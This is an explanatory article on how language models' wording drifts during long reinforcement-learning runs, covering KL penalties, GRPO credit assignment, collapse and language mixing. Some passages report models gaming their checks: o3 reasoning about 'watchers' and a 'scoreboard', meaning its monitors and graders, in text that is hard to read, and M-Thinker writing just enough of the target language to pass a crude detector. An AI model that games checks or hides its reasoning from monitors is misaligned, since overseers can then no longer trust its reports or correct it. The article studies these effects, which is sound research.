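# Off-distribution drift in long reinforcement-learning runs on language models

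## What is off-distribution drift?

Off-distribution drift happens when a language model's writing gradually moves away from the kind of text it produced at the start of reinforcement learning. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) further trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in March 2025, to write fast code for graphics processors. The model always began its reasoning with "Okay," before this training, but after 40 steps it began with things like "Okay Amigos".

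The reward depended only on whether the code gave correct results and how fast it ran, not on the greeting. Similar changes appear in many published training runs. People often check a model's work by reading its reasoning, which gets harder as the reasoning stops resembling ordinary language. Developers who tested a scoring program on normal prose may also end up using it on kinds of text they never tested.

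### How reinforcement learning changes what a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training that the model assigns probabilities to text by predicting the next token from the tokens so far, and that it produces a response by repeating this step. The policy is the rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Before any reinforcement learning, a model gets its policy from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. It is often then trained to imitate selected example answers.

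Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy using the model's own responses. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and an update makes the tokens of the better responses more probable and those of the worse ones less probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares each response with the others to the same prompt. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a maths problem are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a response gets that response's advantage, even tokens unrelated to the maths.

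The simplest rewards are outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result, such as a correct answer or a passed test. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a nearly pure case. Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned reward for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags, but the content of that reasoning did not affect the reward. The text a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), William Merrill of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago points out that nothing guarantees this text has any meaning. It may therefore not show how the model reached its answer.

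Many tasks, such as writing a kind letter to a landlord, have no answer key. For these, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook, lists this switch from a reward function to a learned reward model among the main changes to standard reinforcement learning. The switch matters for drift because a reward model is trained on particular texts but will score any text.

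### Two ways to measure the change

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two sets of probabilities. Here the first belongs to the policy in training and the second to a reference model, usually a saved copy from the start of training:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(x) · ln[ policy(x) / reference(x) ]

The sum runs over every possible next token x. For an invented example, suppose a model has just written "Okay" and only three tokens can follow: a comma, "so" and "Amigos". The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. After some training the policy gives them 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The three terms are then

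0.60 · ln(0.60/0.90) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.09) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.01) ≈ −0.24 + 0.01 + 1.02 = 0.79

The divergence between two identical policies would be zero. Nearly all of the 0.79 comes from "Amigos", which the policy now writes often and the starting model almost never wrote. Swapping the two models lowers the divergence to about 0.32, because the starting model gives so little probability to the token where their probabilities differ most. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each position. Many training recipes subtract a multiple of this sum, called the KL penalty, from the reward.

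Perplexity applies to a particular text rather than to a pair of models. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ) )

where p is the probability that some model gave each token in its place. Take the three tokens "Okay", "Amigos" and a comma. If the starting model gives them 0.95, 0.01 and 0.50, the perplexity is about 5.9, roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among six tokens each time. If the trained policy gives them 0.95, 0.30 and 0.50, it is about 1.9. The text is the same in both cases, so a perplexity figure means little until one knows which model supplied the probabilities.

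*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a paper on training models to search for information, tracks the policy's perplexity as one sign of language breakdown. Low perplexity does not guarantee good prose, because a text stuck in a loop can also be highly predictable. Once a model has written the same phrase twenty times, another repetition is usually very probable.

### Off which distribution?

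"Off-distribution" means improbable relative to some reference distribution. Possible references include the starting model, human text, and a reward model's training data. Text can be improbable under one reference but not another, and this happens more often than one might expect.

"Okay Amigos" was very unusual for QwQ-32B, which had always opened the same way. It is ordinary as human writing and could easily start a forum post. The third reference does not apply, because Baronio and colleagues scored the code by running it and had no reward model.

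Mixed-language text is a different case, because it is unusual in human writing but may be less unusual for the model. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a model writing about "the ratio of相似 triangles", where the Chinese word means "similar". Bilingual people often mix languages this way in conversation, but much less in writing. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B, after pretraining alone, switched languages in about 15% of its answers to maths problems in Chinese.

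The reward model's data can be narrower than either. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, all to questions that needed no extended reasoning, with a maximum length of 8,192 tokens. No explicit length limit applied when the model later scored responses. A clear proof of 12,000 tokens could therefore be good human mathematics and typical of a reasoning model, but still fall outside the reward model's training data. DeepSeek reduced this risk by having the reward model score only the final summary, not the chain of thought.

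Much of the case for a KL penalty relies on a link between staying close to the starting model and staying close to the reward model's training data. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the usual argument that a policy near its starting point produces samples that are in-distribution for the reward model, and so avoids gibberish that happens to score well. This is reasonable if the reward model learned from text much like the starting model's. Otherwise, how far the argument holds has to be tested, and the penalty measures only the distance to the starting model.

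### Five forms of drift

The changes researchers describe fall fairly naturally into five forms: language mixing, changes in length, odd formatting, repetition and hard-to-read text. For length, *Closing the Loop* (2026) follows a run on maths problems with a looped language model, which passes text through the same layers several times. Hao, Jin and colleagues show clear examples of odd formatting in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), for which they trained small models to call outside software. The best-known examples of repetition and hard-to-read text come from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn discusses several of them in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), and Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examine the model's vocabulary in *Metagaming matters for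 training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026).

| Form | Short example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Language mixing | "the ratio of相似 triangles" | Li and colleagues |
| Repetition | "they escalate—they vantage—they escalate—they disclaim" | 1a3orn |
| Length growth | Responses go from about 500 tokens to 3,000 | *Closing the Loop* |
| Odd formatting | "The result is", then an empty software call in the middle of the sentence | Hao and colleagues |
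| Hard-to-read reasoning | "They can inspect vantage of conversation" | OpenAI |

The forms overlap. Repetition makes a response longer, and the o3 passage in the second row is also hard to read. Length growth differs somewhat from the other forms, since each sentence of a very long response can be ordinary.

Reasoning can also become hard to read when normal-looking words are used in new ways. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading the model. A reader looking for strange text would probably miss such terms, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot them. By contrast, "disclaim" and "illusions" stand out immediately in o3's degenerate passages.

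### Drift and collapse

Drift is gradual and can go on for a long time while the reward rises, whereas collapse is a rapid fall into repetitive or meaningless output, usually with a loss of reward. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, states that leaving out the KL term can let a model drift far from its original policy, and that training can collapse suddenly, particularly once the model produces only a narrow range of outputs.

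Hao and colleagues give perhaps the clearest account of drift turning into collapse. They sorted outputs into four states: a well-formed tool call, a normal reply, a "polluted" reply with stray tags in it, and a "collapsed" output. Early in training, their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, kept tool calls and replies separate. Then fragments of the tool-call format appeared in ordinary sentences. Later, most outputs shrank to an empty call followed by the end-of-turn marker. The reward dropped suddenly, and the KL divergence spiked and stayed high. Even so, the model did relatively well when tested with a different prompt format, so Hao and colleagues infer that the underlying skill had survived. If they are right, a collapse on the training format is weak evidence that a model has forgotten how to do the task.

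The run in *Closing the Loop* went through the same two phases, with the drift appearing in response length. Responses grew sixfold while the reward was still rising. By step 120 they had reached 6,500 tokens, and three quarters of them hit the length limit before they were finished. The average reward fell from 0.69 between steps 61 and 80 to 0.23 in the last 20 of the run's 140 steps. The cause was a component specific to looped models, which sets how many passes the model makes through its layers. A second run that shielded this component from the reward signal stayed stable. Even after the collapse, the first model scored 41.8 on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, up from 25.8 before training.

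*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) notes that the reward often deteriorates before the final collapse, which gives some warning. But drift need not lead to collapse, and strange text does not always lower the reward. *CWM* (2025) found that gibberish typically became rarer at first in the training of a coding model, but could increase later, when some gibberish attempts succeeded and the updates reinforced them.

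### How long is a long run?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and the CWM run for more than 16,500, but other runs broke down within 100 steps. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) reports a coding run with a pass-or-fail reward. The researchers stopped it at step 28, after its pass rate on one benchmark dropped from 58.5% to 50.2% in eight steps. The "Okay Amigos" run was producing junk before step 70.

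This is partly because the amount of training in a step varies. In the run that stopped at step 28, an attempt at a software problem could take tens of thousands of tokens and included dozens of exchanges with the programming environment. The number of samples per step explains less than one might think, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the final Kevin run both used 512, although Kevin made two updates from each batch.

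DeepSeek-R1-Zero also started from a pretrained model, while QwQ-32B had already been through heavy post-training. Baronio and colleagues warn that further reinforcement learning could easily destabilise a heavily post-trained model. The tasks and training settings differed too, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause.

The number of training steps is therefore a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. KL divergence from the reference model is a better one, provided the reference is still the starting model. DeepSeek's developers replaced their reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so a low KL divergence late in that run would show only that the policy had changed little since the last replacement.

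## Why can the wording change while the score keeps rising?

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that over the same run, the model's reasoning began to mix English and Chinese and became harder to read. Both could happen because the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

### How an unrelated word gets credit

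*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage: the response's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says typical training with outcome rewards still works this way.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a maths problem and four are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Suppose also that four of the eight happen to contain a foreign word, and three of those four are correct.

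| Responses | Correct | Wrong | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the foreign word | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Without it | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |

On balance, the update makes the foreign word more probable, even if the word had nothing to do with the maths. A useful algebraic step in the same four responses would get the same credit.

An odd phrase that happens to appear in a correct response is reinforced more strongly on hard problems. If only one response in eight is correct, the standard deviation falls to 0.33, and every part of that response, including the odd phrase, gets an advantage of +2.65. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

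Some correct answers contain faulty text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to mark local errors in responses with positive advantages from the first 50 GRPO updates of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The marked errors covered between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint, and all of these tokens got positive credit. These raw counts show that such tokens persist, but not what share of the text they make up.

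### Does the luck cancel out?

In the next group, the foreign word may appear mostly in wrong answers, which will make its average advantage negative. If the word has no connection with success, these chance effects average out to zero. In groups like the one above, chance typically shifts the word's average advantage by about 0.38 in either direction. Averaging over 100 groups reduces the typical error to about 0.04, and averaging over 10,000 groups reduces it to about 0.004.

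A real difference in success does not shrink like this. Suppose half of all responses contain the word, and these are correct 52% of the time, while those without it are correct 48% of the time. The overall success rate is then 50%, so the average advantage is (0.52 − 0.50)/0.5 = +0.04 for responses with the word and −0.04 for those without it. Luck could easily hide this difference after 100 groups, but after 10,000 the steady effect is about ten times larger than the typical error. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 333,000 groups, so even a very slight tendency could add up.

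The gap between 52% and 48% could exist even if the word doesn't help. The model may tend to use the word alongside a solution method that works more often. The word would still get +0.04, but replacing it with an English translation would not lower the score.

The cancelling argument also assumes that the policy stays the same from group to group. In practice each update changes the policy, so a lucky word becomes more common in the next batch. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows how much a model can change when the rewards are random. In one experiment, two checkpoints of OLMo-2-1124-7B trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. The checkpoints were only 5 billion tokens apart, after almost 3,900 billion tokens of earlier training. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, the later one's score rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier one's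 ended at 9.5% at most. The responses stayed fixed, unlike in an ordinary run, so luck had less chance to average out. Even so, the result suggests that the effect of uninformative rewards depends heavily on the starting model.

Assigning credit more precisely would probably solve only part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues' method compares a model's internal features at each token with those in other responses to the same question, and gives more credit to tokens that resemble those in correct responses. In the example above, the foreign word appears mostly in correct responses, so this method might well favour it too. Lou and colleagues reduce the positive credit of tokens that are much less probable than the model's predictions at that point would suggest. This should slow the spread of a rare foreign word at first. But their method uses the current policy's probabilities, so the protection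 should fade as the word becomes common.

### Five possible causes

The wording could have changed for at least five reasons, and a rising score does not show which. An intervention would have different results depending on the cause.

| Cause | What to expect if it is at work |
|---|---|
| The change helps the task | Preventing the change lowers the score |
| Nothing corrects it | Preventing the change costs little, and repeated runs may drift in different directions |
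| The loss formula favours it | A different formula with the same reward stops the change |
| A numerical fault feeds it | The change fades once the software computes consistent probabilities |
| The reward pays for it directly | A plain rewrite of the same content scores lower, even if people prefer it |

Longer reasoning plausibly raises the score by giving a model room to check its work. Dropped grammar more likely persists because nothing in training corrects it. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, cite an agent whose question "is it a cat?" turned into "is cat?". They explain that agents trained only to complete a task have no incentive to preserve the language they started with.

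The next two causes have little to do with what the reward measures. Liu and colleagues argue that because GRPO divides by response length, each token of a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty, which can make responses longer for no benefit. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a severe training-inference mismatch in a few tokens, or even one, often triggered a collapse.

A reward can directly favor strange text, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019). They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. In one test, the reward came from a classifier trained to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. With no KL penalty, the model wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" in response to quite different passages. Its output reached an average score equivalent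 to 99.97% positive.

The causes can combine. A word might spread by luck and later become useful because the model has learned to continue well from it. The tests in the table are also imperfect. For example, a penalty on foreign words changes training in other ways, so a slightly lower score does not prove that the foreign words were helping.

### Language drift before reasoning models

Researchers saw this problem years earlier in programs that talked to each other to complete a task. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 human dialogues, then practised against each other for points. When the researchers updated both networks, the dialogues diverged from human language. They therefore froze one network and, after every four reinforcement-learning updates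 to the other, made one update on the human dialogues.

With these precautions, the language changed only a little. The model's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, which Lewis and colleagues note might reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. But the gain in score did not carry over to negotiations with people. Against the frozen partner, the trained model averaged 7.1 points to 4.2, where the two had been almost level before this training. Against people, it averaged 4.3, slightly less than the 4.7 scored by the model trained only by imitation, and more of its negotiations ended without a deal.

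Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured the drift more directly. One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first network's reward depended only on the probability the second assigned to the correct German sentence, so it did not measure the quality of the English. The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. During training, the German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51 while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

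For a French sentence about a child sitting on a rock, the intermediate English was "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", yet the final German translation was perfect. One model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the human translation had "child", though nothing in its training data linked the two words. The English messages also became very long because training gave the first network no incentive to end them, so the researchers had to impose a length limit.

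Two comparisons suggest that the bad English contributed little to the German score. When Lee and colleagues kept the first network fixed and trained only the second, the German score still rose to 22.37, about three quarters of the full gain. When they added rewards for probable English and for matching a picture of the scene, the English score recovered to as much as 26.24, and the German score in that run was 27.86. The English seems to have drifted because nothing corrected it, rather than because the drift helped. However, the added rewards also brought in new information from captions and pictures, which may explain some of the improvement.

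*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) tested a similar system with people. A speaker network described one of two pictures, and a listener had to pick the right one. The speaker began as an ordinary captioning model and was then rewarded when a listener network, trained at the same time, picked correctly.

| Speaker | Success with its listener network | Success with people | Log-probability of its messages |
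|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model | 0.77 | 0.78 | −8.63 |
| After reward training, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | −442.00 |
| After reward training, with KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | −11.75 |

The success rates are for difficult pairs of pictures, where guessing would give 0.50. A separate language model supplied the log-probabilities. Without the penalty, one description began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. The penalty restored most of the fluency, but people still did worse with its descriptions than with the original captions. Fluent sentences can be wrong about the picture or leave out what distinguishes it from the other picture.

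In both the translation and the picture experiments, the listener network could learn the speaker's odd use of language, so strange messages still worked. To interrupt this, Lu and colleagues trained a temporary copy of the model on the task, had the original imitate the copy's output for a limited number of steps, and then repeated the cycle. The short imitation phase was meant to pass on regular language but not the oddities. The method reduced drift in the French-to-German game and gave better task scores than the methods they compared it with.

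### Why training came to include a KL penalty

*Sequence Tutor* (2016) had already proposed training a model to maximise reward while staying close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues used the same idea with a reward model trained on human preferences. Their modified reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the policy and ρ the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

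"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three reasons for penalizing the policy's KL divergence from the original model. The penalty encourages varied output and keeps the policy near the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the human raters judged only style.

The penalty can also act on individual words, which an outcome reward cannot do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually comes at the end of a response, while the penalty applies to each token. If the policy now often writes a foreign word that was very improbable under the starting model, the penalty applies to that word even when the answer is correct.

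A model can stay close to natural language and still produce bad content. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but training still kept the output close to natural language. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the reversed reward soon led the model to write only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

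### What changed with reasoning models

One of the main arguments for the KL penalty was that it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. That argument is weaker for reasoning models. Liu and colleagues point out that reward-model accuracy is not a concern when a program checks a maths answer against a fixed rule, so they leave out the penalty. This saves memory and computation and may also improve performance.

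This is a good argument about whether the reward remains accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the text coherent, which the argument does not cover. An answer checker gives the same reward to a clear solution and an unreadable one if both end in the right number. Without the KL term, there is often nothing in the training objective that favours ordinary wording, apart from any formatting rules.

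DeepSeek's developers kept a small KL penalty when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero but otherwise left its reasoning free, because they suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. Its accuracy gains are consistent with that idea, but without a matched run in which the model had to write readable reasoning throughout, it is unclear how much the freedom contributed.

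The responses are also far longer than in the earlier experiments. In the translation game, one reward covered a single sentence. Late in training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per response, and every token in a response received the same advantage. Lou and colleagues studied the effect of length in a small artificial task where they knew the best action at every step. Giving each step its own credit worked better than sharing one score across the whole sequence, and the difference grew with sequence length. Real reasoning is much less tidy than this task, but the result suggests that long responses make it harder to separate useful steps from the text around them.

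A reasoning model resembles the pairs of networks that learned together, because it reads its own earlier tokens as it writes. A single update can therefore change both how it uses a word and how it responds to that word later. In principle, a word like "punk" could take on a private meaning within one model, and the final answer could still be correct.

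## Why do reasoning models start to mix languages?

Reasoning models often start to mix languages because they solve more problems in one language than in another, and an outcome reward makes the more successful language more common. This explanation has the most evidence, but it doesn't cover every case. Many foreign words make no difference to the answer, and some models keep reasoning in a language they are weak in throughout training.

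*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the language mixing in R1-Zero to its base model, which was trained on text in many languages, especially English and Chinese. This explains how R1-Zero could write in both languages, but not why reinforcement learning would lead it to mix them.

### What counts as mixing?

Researchers use "language mixing" to describe both dropping a few foreign words into the reasoning and reasoning almost entirely in a language other than the prompt's. Their measures of language mixing can rank the same answers very differently.

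The simplest measure of language mixing is the share of words in the target language, which is usually the language of the prompt. Li and colleagues also count switches, the points where the text changes from one language to another. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, use a program to identify the language of each line, then compute the entropy of the mix, −Σ p · ln p, where p is the fraction of lines in each language. The entropy is zero if every line is in the same language and grows as the text spreads more evenly over more languages.

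| Invented 100-word answer to a Ukrainian question | Share in Ukrainian | Switches | Entropy by line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five single English words scattered through it | 95% | 10 | About 0 |
| First half in Ukrainian, second half in English | 50% | 1 | 0.69 |
| English throughout | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last answer has no language switches and zero entropy, even though none of it is in the language of the question. Measuring the share of Ukrainian words detects this, but it can't show whether the foreign words come in one block or many small pieces.

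### A reward for keeping to one language

To reduce the mixing, DeepSeek's developers added a language consistency reward when they trained R1:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words)

*DeepSeek-R1* adds the share of the chain of thought that is in the target language directly to the rest of the reward. If a right answer earns 1 and we ignore the reward for correct formatting, a right answer with 80% of its reasoning in the target language gets 1.8. A right answer reasoned entirely in another language gets 1.0, the same as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the target language.

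Tiny differences in wording can matter because GRPO divides each response's reward, measured from the group's mean, by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses to an easy problem are correct, but four are entirely in the target language and four are 98% in it. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.01, so the first four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, the same as right and wrong answers get when half the group is right. On easy problems, the language reward may therefore have a much stronger effect than its size suggests.

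DeepSeek's developers tested the language-consistency reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller relative of R1. Language consistency fell gradually during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward did about equally well on maths but slightly worse on coding. The developers accepted the drop in coding performance because people found the output more readable.

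Later papers, including those by Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, cite this result as a sign that mixing languages may help models reason. The evidence for that is fairly weak because the test used one small model, performance dropped in coding but not in maths, and a language reward also changes training in other ways.

### Cross-lingual collapse

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes a much larger change, which it calls cross-lingual collapse. A model trained on problems in one language starts to reason in the language that dominated its pretraining, usually English, while its accuracy rises. This differs from collapse in the sense used so far because the text remains meaningful and the reward goes up.

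The researchers used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, into five languages. They then trained three small models with GRPO and rewarded only correct answers. One model, OLMo2-1B, had learned almost entirely from English, while the other two had more multilingual training. To measure the language of an answer, the researchers removed the formulas and sorted the remaining words by script.

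Llama-3.2-3B is the clearest example. Training on Ukrainian problems raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its answers fell to 0.3%. Most of the switch away from Ukrainian happened between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also rose sharply. The model got one problem wrong in Ukrainian at step 100 and solved it in English at step 200.

The table gives the gain in accuracy on GSM8K in percentage points, followed by the final share of words in the target language.

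| Training language | OLMo2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +34.3; 0.3% | +7.4; 94.1% | +1.3; 92.9% |
| Japanese | +45.4; 2.3% | +6.6; 96.4% | +7.5; 95.8% |
| Korean | +39.9; 14.3% | +14.5; 82.4% | +3.5; 94.3% |
| Thai | +27.2; 1.4% | +16.3; 84.1% | +31.7; 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | +37.8; 0.3% | +17.1; 0.3% | +4.9; 99.3% |

OLMo2-1B switched to English in every language and made very large gains. The other two models, Llama and Qwen, are less predictable. The paper links collapse to how much pretraining text is available in a language, and both models did keep Chinese and Japanese. But Llama kept Thai and lost Ukrainian, while Qwen did the opposite.

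Llama also did not need to switch languages to make a large gain. It gained 16.3 points on Thai problems while still writing mostly in Thai, almost as much as it gained when it switched from Ukrainian to English.

The same pattern appeared in larger models trained on Korean problems. OLMo-2-7B gained 58.3 points and wrote only 0.2% of its words in Korean, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 7.9 points and wrote 92.4% in Korean.

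### How English reinforces itself

A model occasionally responds to a Ukrainian prompt in English. If its English responses are correct more often, each update makes English more common in the next batch.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can speed up. Let p be the share of responses in English, a the success rate of the English responses and b that of the Ukrainian ones. The average reward is pa + (1 − p)b, so an English response beats the average by (1 − p)(a − b). English responses make up a share p of the batch, so the total push towards English is

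p(1 − p)(a − b)

Suppose English responses are right 75% of the time and Ukrainian ones 55%. The push toward English is about 0.004 when 2% of responses are in English, and 0.05, nearly 13 times larger, when half are. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these numbers only slightly. A model could therefore train for some time with little visible change and then switch languages rapidly, much as the model in the Ukrainian run did.

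The formula also suggests why a large difference in ability isn't enough to make a model switch languages. If a model almost never writes in English, p is close to zero and there is very little to reinforce. Qwen's results fit this idea. Before training, the model solved about 37% of the Thai problems and 35% of the Ukrainian ones, against roughly 74% in English, so it had a similar amount to gain from switching in either case. But English made up 9.4% of the words in its Thai answers and 0.7% in its Ukrainian answers. It then switched to English on the Thai problems and kept using Ukrainian on the Ukrainian ones. Two runs are too few to establish the cause, and a share of words isn't quite the same as a share of responses.

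Another experiment in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Llama at a sampling temperature of 0.8 instead of 1.0, which makes a model choose its most probable tokens more often. Llama kept 81.2% of its words in Ukrainian, presumably because it produced English less often during training, so English had fewer chances to spread.

### Harder problems can trigger the switch

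After 2,000 steps of training only on GSM8K, 94.0% of the words in Qwen-2.5-1.5B's GSM8K answers were still Korean. When the researchers added a harder set of maths problems, the share after 2,000 steps was 14.5%.

| Training on Korean problems | GSM8K accuracy | Korean words | MATH-500 accuracy | Korean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, easy problems only | 43.1% | 94.0% | 27.1% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, hard problems added | 47.5% | 14.5% | 46.7% | 2.1% |
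| Imitation, hard problems added | 42.5% | 96.8% | 30.9% | 94.5% |

The model in the last row learned to imitate Korean translations of worked solutions to the same easy and hard problems. It kept writing in Korean but gained much less on MATH-500 than the model trained with GRPO. Part of GRPO's advantage probably came from using English, though the two training methods also differ in other ways.

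The researchers suggest that harder problems widen the difference between reasoning in English and in Korean, which would make a − b larger in the formula above. Hard problems also tend to need longer reasoning, which gives the model more chances to switch languages.

The switch also carried over to other subjects. On Korean general-knowledge questions, the model trained with hard problems wrote 23.4% of its words in Korean, compared with 71.6% for the model trained on easy problems. Its accuracy was only slightly higher (33.4% versus 31.5%), so the model reasoned mostly in English even where this brought little benefit.

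### What it costs to keep the original language

The researchers tried several ways to keep Llama reasoning in Ukrainian. The first row below shows the starting model, and the other rows show results after training.

| Change to the training | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.8% | – |
| None (correct answers only) | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |
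| Bonus if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Discard responses that are half or more English | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Sampling temperature of 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Korean problems added | 72.1% | 0.0% |
| Korean, Chinese and English problems added | 63.5% | 79.6% |

The runs that kept Ukrainian achieved roughly 50–70% of the original gain, which suggests that much of the improvement did not come from English. The remaining five to nine points are a rough estimate of what English added, because each method also changed the training in other ways. A lower temperature, for example, reduces the variety of solutions a model tries in any language.

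These losses are larger than the slight loss in coding that DeepSeek reported. A likely reason is that Llama was much better at maths in English than in Ukrainian, so staying in Ukrainian hurt its performance more. A model that is strong in both English and Chinese loses less by keeping to one of them.

However, the trade-off may not be fixed. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two small M-Thinker models with a stricter rule. A response received a reward of −1 if the detector found any language other than the prompt's. Otherwise, a correct answer earned 1, plus up to 1 more if its reasoning matched the model's own English solution to the same problem. The models reached nearly 100% language consistency and were more accurate than before training.

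M-Thinker had advantages that the Ukrainian runs lacked. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained to imitate about 20,000 correct solutions that a much stronger model had written in the target languages. The reward for matching English solutions also gave the model a way to use its English ability without writing in English.

A perfect consistency score can also be misleading. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that M-Thinker often wrote poor target-language reasoning full of Chinese and English words when a stronger model judged how well its reasoning matched the English. The model had apparently learned to include just enough of the target language to pass a crude language detector. One sample keeps repeating almost the same line of Thai, formulas and broken English.

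### Foreign words in the middle of a sentence

Li and colleagues mostly studied the scattered kind of mixing, in QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of QwQ-32B. On maths problems in Chinese, 77.4% of the model's answers contained at least one language switch, and the average was 7.2 switches per problem, but only 4.3% of the tokens were in a language other than Chinese. On problems in English, 0.6% of answers contained a switch.

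Some of these switches have plausible reasons. The word "undefined" takes one token, while two common Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and for stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes it switched entirely to English after getting stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

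Li and colleagues also compared R1-Zero with R1 on Chinese problems, and the result seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. R1 mixed languages in more of its answers than R1-Zero did, even though only R1 was trained with the language reward.

| Chinese prompts | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one switch | 10.9% | 27.1% |
| Average switches per problem | 0.21 | 4.39 |
| Tokens not in the prompt's language | 0.82% | 0.38% |

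Li and colleagues suggest that their use of greedy decoding may explain this. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it hides foreign words that a model writes only occasionally. In training, DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 1, which would make such words appear more often.

The last row suggests another explanation. R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its text in another language, while R1 switched more often but only briefly. DeepSeek's reward depends on the share of words in the target language, so it does little to prevent brief switches. Eight English words in 2,000 would reduce the language reward by 0.004, which hardly matters in a group with both right and wrong answers.

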